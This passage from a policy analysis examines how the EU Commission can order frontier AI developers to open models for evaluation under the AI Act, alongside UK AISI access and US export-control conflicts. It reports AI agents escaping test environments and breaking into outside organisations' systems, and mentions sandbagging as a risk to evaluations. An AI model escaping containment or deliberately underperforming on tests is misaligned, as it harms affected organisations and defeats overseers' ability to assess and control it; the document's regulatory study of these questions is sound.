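| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
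| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card written two days after the launch, lists a section of the card called "UK AISI Testing". The institute must have finished at least some of its work by then, most likely before the launch. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, not the one on hacking, so the institute may have examined the model's behaviour without repeating the full hacking tests it ran on Mythos Preview.

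There is no comparable evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is also unclear whether the two governments put anything in writing to replace the September request. If they did not, the White House could make the same request before the next launch, and the institute would have no agreement with Washington to cite.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded in September that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. McBride, more pessimistic, called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The return of access for Mythos 5.2 suggests that McBride was too quick to treat the exclusion as the start of a permanent decline, but it does not answer Newton-Rex's criticism. The institute lost access because of a request with no known legal force, and apparently regained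 it because the White House changed its mind.

The British case suggests that a strong technical reputation and good relations with developers can bring the EU earlier access to models, but no right to it. If the Commission builds a strong evaluation team, developers will have more reason to share models with it, as they did with UK AISI. Even then, the AI Office may find it harder than UK AISI to persuade developers to share models voluntarily. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

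## How the European Commission can order a developer to open a model

Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office does not have to rely on a developer's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to order a developer to open a general-purpose model for evaluation, and to fine it for refusing. No order had become public by early December. The Commission does not have to announce one, but officials have talked openly about their first requests for information and would probably have mentioned an order too.

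The AI Act gives the European Commission these powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July after consulting on a draft in the spring. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### From a request for documents to an access decision

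The Commission will normally start by requesting information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

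Documents have limits as evidence because test scores depend on the developer's choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, cautiously assuming that the model could have done the task. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. An evaluator with a version of the model that does not refuse could test whether it can do the task.

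Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information the office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. It applies only to models that the Act classes as posing such risks, broadly the most capable ones. It is meant especially for use after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement.

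The office can act faster when it investigates a systemic risk than when it checks compliance, because only a compliance check requires it to ask for documents first. If a new model had just broken out of its test environment and attacked a hospital, the office could go straight to an evaluation. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a technology trade association, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. That is a fair reading of the rule on compliance checks, but not of the rule on systemic risks.

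The AI Office must still consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, but the Act does not give the Board a veto. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to make this dialogue compulsory before any access decision. The final rules leave it optional, so a developer cannot block a decision by insisting on more talks.

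The access decision must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. The law does not fix the length of that deadline or of the evaluation that follows. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and for a right to extend them, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission added neither. It will have to allow enough time in each decision, or its evaluators could get only the two or three weeks that outside testers had with GPT-5.

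### What a decision can demand

The implementing regulation is much more specific than the Act about the forms of access. In a decision, the Commission can require API access, internal access, and access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also require that evaluators be able to inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go beyond that.

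The Commission can order anything from an ordinary account to full white-box access. Evaluators could read the raw chain of thought and record the model's internal state, or alter that state to see how the model's behaviour changes. The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by providing an account too slow to run thousands of tests.

The regulation does not mention reduced-safeguard versions, although Uuk had asked the Commission to state that its powers cover the model with and without its safeguards. The final text probably covers these versions indirectly. Developers must provide access free of constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a filter that blocks most hacking tasks would surely impede a test of hacking ability. If the company's own staff use a helpful-only copy, the Commission can ask for that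 too. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train such a copy if none existed.

BSA pointed out that many models run on another company's cloud servers, which the developer may have no right to let anyone inspect. It asked the Commission to cover only servers that the developer owns or controls, but the final text has no such limit. However, the Commission can only fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently, so one that had no power to open the servers would have a good defence.

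### Weights and logs

Industry objected most strongly to giving access to weights. BSA argued that ordering developers to share weights contradicts regulators' demand that they guard them closely. It added that governments with weaker security or hostile aims would also demand access. It proposed testing through a controlled API or in a secure environment run by the developer. Uuk replied that API tests cannot detect some risks. He cited METR's warning that its set-up for evaluating OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning a model's deliberate underperformance.

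Both are partly right, because evaluators can often examine a model's internals on the developer's own computers. The regulation refers to "access to model weights", which does not have to mean giving the Commission a copy. The Commission would have a strong case for ordering white-box tests on the developer's servers, but a much weaker one for demanding a copy of the weights unless it had reason to think the developer was interfering with the tests.

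To prevent interference, the Commission can require a developer to switch off any logs that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could see which questions the evaluators ask and adjust the model before the next round. By contrast, developers that grant access voluntarily usually keep records of it. Anthropic, for example, keeps most security users' data to watch for misuse.

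CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with the developer's duty under the Act to keep a systemic-risk model secure. The objection has some force, because if someone stole the weights during the evaluation, there might be no record of who did it. A sensible order would stop the developer from recording the evaluators' questions and the model's answers but let it log who connected and when. The words "to the extent necessary" allow such an order.

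The draft was harsher in some respects. The table lists the main changes, based on accounts of the draft from BSA, CCIA Europe, Uuk and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A list of types, with no test of need | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
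| Logging | Developer must "disable and remove" it if asked | Developer must "disable" it if asked |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Each expert must declare them |
| Experts' past contracts | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months |
| Developer's view of an expert | No right to comment | Developer can send reasoned observations |
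| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The Commission conceded more on procedure than on its powers. Despite BSA's objections, it kept access to source code and weights, the right to modify the system's state, and employee-level access. The new test of what is "appropriate" could matter in court, because a developer can argue that the Commission asked for more than its stated purpose required.

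### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can invite applications and keep a standing list, use the EU's ordinary procurement rules, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. CCIA Europe objected to using panel members because one of the panel's main tasks is to warn the AI Office about dangerous models. A member who had helped to issue a warning could then be appointed to test whether it was justified.

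Experts have to be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under evaluation. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, has had recent contracts with one, or has done earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these automatically rules an expert out. Uuk contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years.

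A strict rule would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. METR, for instance, has tested models under agreements with several leading developers, and the Commission would probably have to treat those agreements as relevant ties. Uuk acknowledged this and proposed letting people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, with tighter limits afterwards. He also wanted to ban evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an evaluation. The final rules contain no such ban, so an expert could assess a company's model in March and join the company in May. This is a weakness, because the prospect of a very well-paid job could lead an expert to soften a report.

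Experts appointed by the Commission must keep what they learn confidential under the Act and under the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which still applies after their work ends. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have proper security procedures or can use someone else's. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the expert unsuitable.

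### Corrective measures and fines

After an evaluation, the Commission can use *Article 93* to require a developer to meet its basic duties on documentation and copyright, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recall as an option for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also accept a developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding.

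Access matters because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying system card or newspaper report would not be enough. Without an evaluation, the Commission could still restrict the model or fine the developer for breaking the Act, but it could not take the milder step of ordering the developer to fix a particular safeguard.

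*Article 101* sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 per cent, or €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. Because the formula uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is low relative to current sales for companies that grow very fast. If a developer's turnover rose from €4 billion to €20 billion in a year, a fine during the second year could not exceed €120 million, or 0.6 per cent of its current sales.

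Refusing access is a separate ground for a fine, as is giving false or incomplete information. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. BSA also wanted an oral hearing, but the final rules do not provide for one. On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

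The Commission may lack a way to keep up the pressure after that. Both the Act and the implementing regulation mention periodic penalty payments, which usually grow with each day of delay. Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be, and the final regulation does not either. A developer that preferred to pay and keep its model closed might therefore face only one fine for each refusal. The Commission could perhaps issue a new access decision and fine the developer again, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

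### Keeping a model off the market

Even before it opens a case, the Commission can order interim measures against a developer under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

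To use this power to punish a developer for refusing to open a model, the Commission would have to show both a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. The refusal itself might count as the breach, since the Act obliges developers to provide access. But it would not prove the risk, so the Commission would need other evidence, such as an incident or another institute's test results. Findings like UK AISI's on Mythos Preview might be enough.

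CCIA Europe argues that the Commission had no right to create this power. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and CCIA Europe says the law allows interim measures only for AI systems, the products that companies build with models, not for the models themselves. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so Article 5(3) merely lets it do so sooner. Uuk, who supported the power, also called it a clarification.

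CCIA Europe seems to be right on the narrow legal point. The Act asked the Commission to write rules on how to conduct evaluations and on safeguards for developers facing fines, and a power to block a product before a case has begun does not fit easily into either category. CCIA Europe had also asked, as a fallback, that the developer have a right to be heard first, but the Commission did not add one. The first developer whose launch is blocked this way would very likely go to court.

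### What developers have already promised

Many developers have promised some openness under the EU's code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to PPC Land, the companies that committed to it include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta declined. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Signatories with a systemic-risk model send the AI Office a report on its risks, tests and safeguards by the time they place the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter one in the meantime. The office may therefore see no report until the model goes on sale. The code has no equivalent of the 30-day window that American agencies can get under the June executive order.

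The report should reach the office without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the US government classified its test results on a new model, an American developer could therefore leave them out of its report and still keep its promise.

Signatories also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, with two main exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, and the second is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. The company chooses the evaluators and does not have to include the AI Office. After release, signatories are supposed to give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards. BSA points out that they can do this through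 an API or secure hardware, without sharing weights.

The AI Office has begun to check on these promises. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents with their AI agents. Henna Virkkunen said in a speech that the requests covered "external evaluation", according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### If Washington forbids what Brussels orders

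Suppose the Commission orders an American developer to give Commission evaluators access to a model's weights by 31 March. The developer's turnover last year was €20 billion. On 10 March the US Commerce Department sends the developer an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, so the developer needs a licence before any foreign person can have access to the model.

The developer would probably apply for a licence and ask the Commission for more time. The Commission can extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires, and a letter threatening criminal penalties is a good reason. An extension helps only briefly if the department refuses the licence or does not decide.

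The developer could also offer more limited access, such as tests through an API, instead of the weights. This would largely remove the conflict if the American rule covered only weights, as the Biden administration's abandoned rule did, because evaluators in Brussels could send questions to a server in California. Under a letter like the one in June, the developer would need a licence for those tests too, wherever the foreign evaluators were.

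The Commission could also appoint an American expert who works in the United States. The implementing regulation does not reserve the role for EU citizens, and an American in the United States is not a foreign person. But the Commission is a foreign person, and the department could argue that access for its expert amounts to access for the Commission. EU rules also require experts to keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission, so the Commission would have to agree to take only the expert's test results. Nobody has tried this, and a cautious developer would want the US government's approval first.

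If none of this works, the developer has to decide which government to disobey. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also impose civil penalties and take away a company's right to export. The Commission could fine the developer up to €600 million for refusing access. It could also try to restrict the model in the EU, which might cost the developer more than the fine.

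The developer would almost certainly obey the US government even though the European fine is far larger, because its executives live in the United States and would not risk prison to satisfy a European regulator. In June, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter it disagreed with.

The developer could instead take the model off the EU market. It would lose its European sales and could still be fined for an earlier refusal, since the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and longer if its investigation restarts that period. The developer could also ask the EU courts to annul the access decision and suspend it in the meantime, or ask an American judge to strike down the letter. The June letter was legally weakest where it treated ordinary use of a model as an export, so a challenge would be harder in a case about weights.

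It is unsettled whether the Commission could fine a developer for obeying American law. Refusing access would be intentional in the ordinary sense, and Article 101 contains no exception for orders from another government. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and a court might well reduce the fine for a company that had applied for a licence, offered alternatives and been open about the problem. A developer that had encouraged the US government to send the letter would deserve much less sympathy, though such encouragement would be hard to prove.

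A court might also ask whether the Commission needed the weights. If tests on the developer's servers would have served the same purpose, the order might not meet the requirement that access be "appropriate". The developer would then win without the court having to rule on American law.

The US and the EU would probably negotiate. The Commerce Department exempted a list of organisations in its letter of 26 June 2026, and it could also exempt the AI Office. The Commission could then evaluate the model, but only with US permission.

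### Whether the AI Office is ready

According to Agence Europe, the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a respectable team, but UK AISI has far more technical staff, and the AI Office's unit must also enforce rules. The public figures don't make clear how many of the 40 could run a demanding evaluation themselves.

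Forkast, a news site, reported that the office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications closing on 8 September, which would bring the total to about 165. That implies about 125 existing staff, fewer than the June total of more than 140. The new posts include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

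The EU AI Office has had problems with funding and hiring for some time. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of UK AISI's initial funding, and reported that at least two of the office's staff had left for UK AISI.

Outside experts could fill some of the gap. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the office has appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser on subjects that include model testing. But the panel is advisory, and Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own staff. No contract for an evaluation under the new rules has become public.

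A lack of facilities may be the Commission's biggest constraint, because its secure testing platform and its own evaluation capacity are still in preparation. Until they are ready, bringing a frontier model's weights to Brussels would be reckless and possibly unlawful, because the Act requires authorities to protect the sensitive information they obtain. The AI Office could much more easily order API access to a version with its filters off and have a small team run existing hacking tests on it. Those tests would give it more first-hand knowledge of a model like Mythos 5.2 than it is known to have now.

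## Whether European law reaches a model that is not sold in Europe

The Commission can order access to a model only if the AI Act applies to it. For general-purpose models, most of the Act's duties apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that uses a model only in its own laboratory, or gives it only to American partners, may never do so. The Commission faced this problem almost as soon as it had its new powers, because AI agents had just escaped from American companies' test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

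### The first requests for information

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three organisations, and Google described a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, although the AI Act required it to.

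The AI Office's first requests for information, in late August, covered more than these incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not say which companies received the questions. In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

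By then the press was linking the requests to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The office has not said publicly what was missing. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A developer's public account of an incident could easily leave out these details.

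Bloomberg dates the requests to the two companies to October, not August. There may have been a second, more specific set. But the topics Virkkunen listed in a speech on 14 October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were much the same as in August, so some reports may be describing the original requests.

The Commission had not announced a formal case by 6 December. Bloomberg reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The companies did not necessarily accept, by replying, that the Act covers what happened.

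Lawyers doubt that European law reaches a model that is not sold in Europe, because the incidents took place during testing and the AI Act exempts some research. The Commission says publicly that its rules are sufficient. Virkkunen called them adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that lawyers have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company supplies something to the market.

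### Different rules for systems and models

An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and tools. The part of Article 2(1) reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman lists several links with the EU that can bring an AI system under the Act, but only one that can bring in a general-purpose model.

| Link with the EU | AI system | General-purpose model |
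|---|---|---|
| The provider places it on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| The provider puts it into service in the EU | Covered | Not listed |
| An organisation located in the EU uses it | Covered | Not listed |
| Someone uses its output in the EU | Covered | Not listed |

"Making available" means supplying a product for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to the organisation that will use it or for the provider's own use in the EU.

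Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 similarly excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

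The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit that definition well, even though the agents reached real organisations. The Commission would have a better argument if a developer had knowingly given an agent access to the live internet.

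The EU amended part of Article 2 in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a law meant to simplify its AI rules. Officials and lawyers were still arguing about the research exemption in the autumn, so it evidently survived.

### What recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines add

An EU law begins with recitals, which help courts interpret it but do not create duties. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. But the rules for models should not apply when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The recital then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and immediately afterwards excludes models used before release solely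 for research, development and prototyping.

Lawyers on either side could quote this recital. Its sentence on systemic risk may mean that the exception for internal processes does not cover developers of frontier models. The safer reading is that the sentence confirms duties the articles already impose, because a recital cannot extend a law to something its articles leave out.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the terms, but they do not bind the courts. Their examples of placing a model on the market, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, include offering it through an API, in the cloud or inside a website's chatbot. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can also count if a product or service for others depends on it or if it affects the rights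 of people in the EU.

The guidelines give much less help with models still in development. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the Commission had promised to clarify what developers must do before releasing a model, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation. It also notes that every example in the guidelines refers to the EU market.

The Commission has since told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The code of practice also covers development before release. This reading makes sense for a model that the developer later sells in the EU, since a duty to control dangerous abilities would achieve little if it applied only after release. It is much less convincing for a model that never reaches the EU, because the developer may never become its "provider" under the Act.

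It also matters whether the models in the summer's incidents were already on sale. Article 2(8) applies only to testing before release, so it would not protect a developer whose released model escaped from a later test. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

### Apollo's case for covering internal use

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has argued in detail for applying the Act to models that stay inside a company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the use of such models "internal deployment" and accepts that whether the Act covers it is an open question. Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and a developer may never release some models.

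Apollo's memorandum sets out four routes by which the Act might apply. Take an American developer that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin:

- It may be putting an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
- It may be placing the system on the EU market, if supplying it for use in its own business is enough.
- The Dublin office may count as a deployer located in the EU, meaning an organisation that uses the system there.
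- If the agent runs only in California but sends its work to Dublin, someone is using its output in the EU.

The own-use route is the strongest, because the definition of "putting into service" expressly mentions own use. The market route stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", since the developer would be supplying only itself. The deployer route is plausible but depends on where the staff work.

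It is hard to limit how far the Act reaches through a model's output. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that one AI-generated item made in the United States and shared on social media in the EU could bring the original provider under the Act. The Commission has said in guidance on the Act's transparency rules that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself, but the law firm finds it unclear how a provider can show that the use was any of these.

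All four routes concern AI systems, while the Commission's power to order access under Article 92 concerns general-purpose models. Apollo uses recital 97 to connect them. Employees usually work with a model inside a system that gives it tools and permissions. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, argues that the model should count as placed on the market once the developer has built it into such a system.

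The memorandum notes that Article 2(1) mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Apollo finds this objection unpersuasive because of recital 97, but it seems stronger than that. The legislators used both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" in the same sentence, so they may well have left the second out of the rule for models on purpose, and recital 97 itself contains an exception for internal processes. A court might accept Apollo's reading for an agent that the Dublin staff use every day, but it would have to go much further for one used only in San Francisco, because that is not own use in the EU.

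Apollo is more convincing when it argues that the exclusion for scientific research is narrow. Article 2(6) requires science to be the sole purpose of both developing and using the model. Apollo distinguishes science from product development by drawing on EU chemicals law, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale. A deliberately flawed model built for study would probably qualify for the exclusion, as would a simulation of how a fruit fly walks, but a model that a commercial developer uses to help build its next product probably would not. Apollo accepts that the Commission could take a broader view and include AI research on the scale of CERN's particle collider.

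Apollo interprets Article 2(8) as exempting testing only until the developer first deploys the model, even internally. On this reading, tests of a model that staff already use would no longer be exempt. Apollo does not specify exactly which research and training activities are exempt before then.

### An invented case: one break-in, three readings

A developer finishes training a model in January. In February it gives the model to its staff, including some in Dublin, as part of an internal coding agent. In March the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems. In June the developer starts selling the model in the EU.

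If the Act applies only from the first sale, it does not cover the March test, although the developer must consider the break-in when it assesses the model's risks in June. If the Commission is right about the lifecycle, the June sale also makes the developer responsible for its precautions in March. If Apollo is right, the Act has applied since February, because the Dublin staff were using the model.

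Suppose instead that the developer, alarmed by the break-in, cancels the European launch. The Commission's lifecycle argument then becomes very weak, because the model never reaches the EU market, even though it may still be running in California with the same faults. Apollo's argument still holds, but only because of the office in Dublin.

### Four kinds of release

The table gives the better reading for four situations and the point that a developer and the Commission would be most likely to dispute.

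| Situation | On the EU market? | What is contested |
|---|---|---|
| On public sale in the EU | Yes | How far duties extend to earlier testing |
| Given to a few EU partners | Probably yes | Whether a restricted preview is still testing |
| Limited to US organisations | Probably not | Whether a public product contains the same model |
| Used only inside the developer | Usually not | Use by EU staff or to run services for Europeans |

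The EU AI Act clearly applies to a model sold to the public in Europe, even if the developer and its servers are in the United States. But the Act applies to each model separately, so OpenAI's sale of GPT-6 Astra in Europe does not also place an unreleased successor on the market.

A model can be on the EU market even if only a few partners there have access, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers and covers free supply. Anthropic therefore probably placed Mythos 5 on the EU market when it gave ENISA access for defensive work, if it had not already done so by supplying a European company. Anthropic could reply that a restricted preview counts as testing. That argument would be more persuasive if partners only reported faults during a short trial, but Project Glasswing's members use the model to secure their own software.

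Giving an authority a model solely for evaluation should probably not count as placing it on the market, because the authority is examining the model rather than using it. If it did count, a developer that volunteered an unreleased model to the AI Office would become subject to the Act's duties by doing so, and would have a good reason to refuse access.

Mythos 5.1 was limited to US organisations, at least at its launch in September, so Anthropic probably did not place that product on the EU market then. But Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, uses the same underlying model. If European customers could buy Fable 5.1, the Commission could argue that the shared model was already on the EU market and order access to it with the filters off.

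This argument is promising because Article 92 concerns the model, not just the product that customers see. Anthropic could answer that it supplies the two versions separately, for different uses and on different terms. No court has decided whether that makes them different models. The argument would not have worked for Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic had no public version of it.

It is also harder to tell whether the law applies when an American partner has engineers in Munich who use the model, because the developer has supplied an American company but people are using the model in the EU. The developer would be in a stronger position if its contract banned such use. According to PPC Land, the guidelines keep the original developer responsible when another company builds the model into its own product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

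A model used only for experiments in a Californian laboratory is almost certainly outside the Act. If the developer uses the model to run a service for Europeans, such as by screening customers' requests, it could count as placed on the market even though no customer deals with it directly. A model that writes code for the developer's next chatbot is a harder case. The developer can say that human programmers could have written the code, but this argument will become less believable as the developer relies on the model for more of the work.

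### Harm without a sale

A developer can therefore weaken the Commission's claim to inspect a model by not supplying it in Europe. Withholding a mass-market chatbot would be expensive, but withholding a model that only a few hundred organisations will use costs much less. A developer may also withhold a model without wanting to escape inspection. Slaughter and May expects uncertainty about the Act's reach to delay some products or keep them from European customers. If the US government persuades a developer to limit a model to American organisations, European agencies lose access as users, and the Commission may also lose the legal basis for access to evaluate it.

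The model can still do harm in Europe. Someone could steal it, misuse a partner's login or direct it at a European hospital from abroad, and the summer's incidents showed that an agent can reach outside systems without a criminal's help. Such an attack would not necessarily bring the model under the Act, because it would not show that the developer had made the model available on the EU market. It would be evidence of danger, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health or safety. The rule on output would probably not apply either, because it covers systems rather than models and the hospital would be the target of the output, not its user.

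Victims may have claims under other laws, such as the EU's product liability directive, which Gori mentions. A manufacturer sued under the directive can defend itself by arguing that it never meant the product to leave its control. Gori asks whether that should be enough or whether authorities should examine what the company did to keep the product from getting out. A successful claim could cover the hospital's losses, but it would not give the AI Office a right to test the model.

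### Ways to close the gap

The Commission says it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, but it could probably do more to hold companies to their promises. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that it should check whether signatories of the code of practice are keeping their commitments to reassess risks and report incidents. He also wants regulators to clarify what they can require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. This could start quickly, but it depends on companies having signed the code. Pandit also warns that a developer may say it has shut down the model and moved to another.

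New guidelines could fill the gap that Orrick identified. The Commission could state when duties begin during development and whether use by staff in the EU is enough to trigger them, and it could adopt Apollo's reading. Developers would at least know the Commission's position before an incident. But the EU's courts could reject that position, and the rules on models in Article 2(1) would remain an obstacle.

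Legislators could remove that obstacle by naming internal use in the Act. As Pistillo notes, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also wants clearer rules, backed by dissuasive fines and more resources for the AI Office.

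The EU would still have to decide what connects an internal model in California to Europe. It could require any developer that sells a frontier model in the EU to open its unreleased frontier models to evaluation as well. That would cover OpenAI and Anthropic much better than the present rules. It would also provoke a serious dispute with the US government, which would object to a foreign regulator claiming a right to examine American models that no European had bought.

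CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) focuses on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but people could still download the weights. CEPS proposes placing obligations on platforms that distribute weights, including GitHub and Hugging Face. This might slow the spread of a dangerous open model, but it would not help regulators get access to a closed model, because its weights are not distributed through those platforms.

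Virkkunen has also called for international safety rules, which could cover models wherever companies sell them. The United States and China would have to agree to those rules, and both governments have rejected calls to slow AI development. Without such an agreement, even a broader AI Act would be hard to enforce against a developer with no European business. The Commission could fine the developer, but would have no EU sales to restrict if it refused to pay.

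## Proposals to place European inspectors inside AI laboratories

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a particular model for a stated purpose. In October 2026 Hungary proposed more continuous oversight by a team of EU experts, who would follow the most advanced models through development and testing and could stop work on any they judged too risky.

### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

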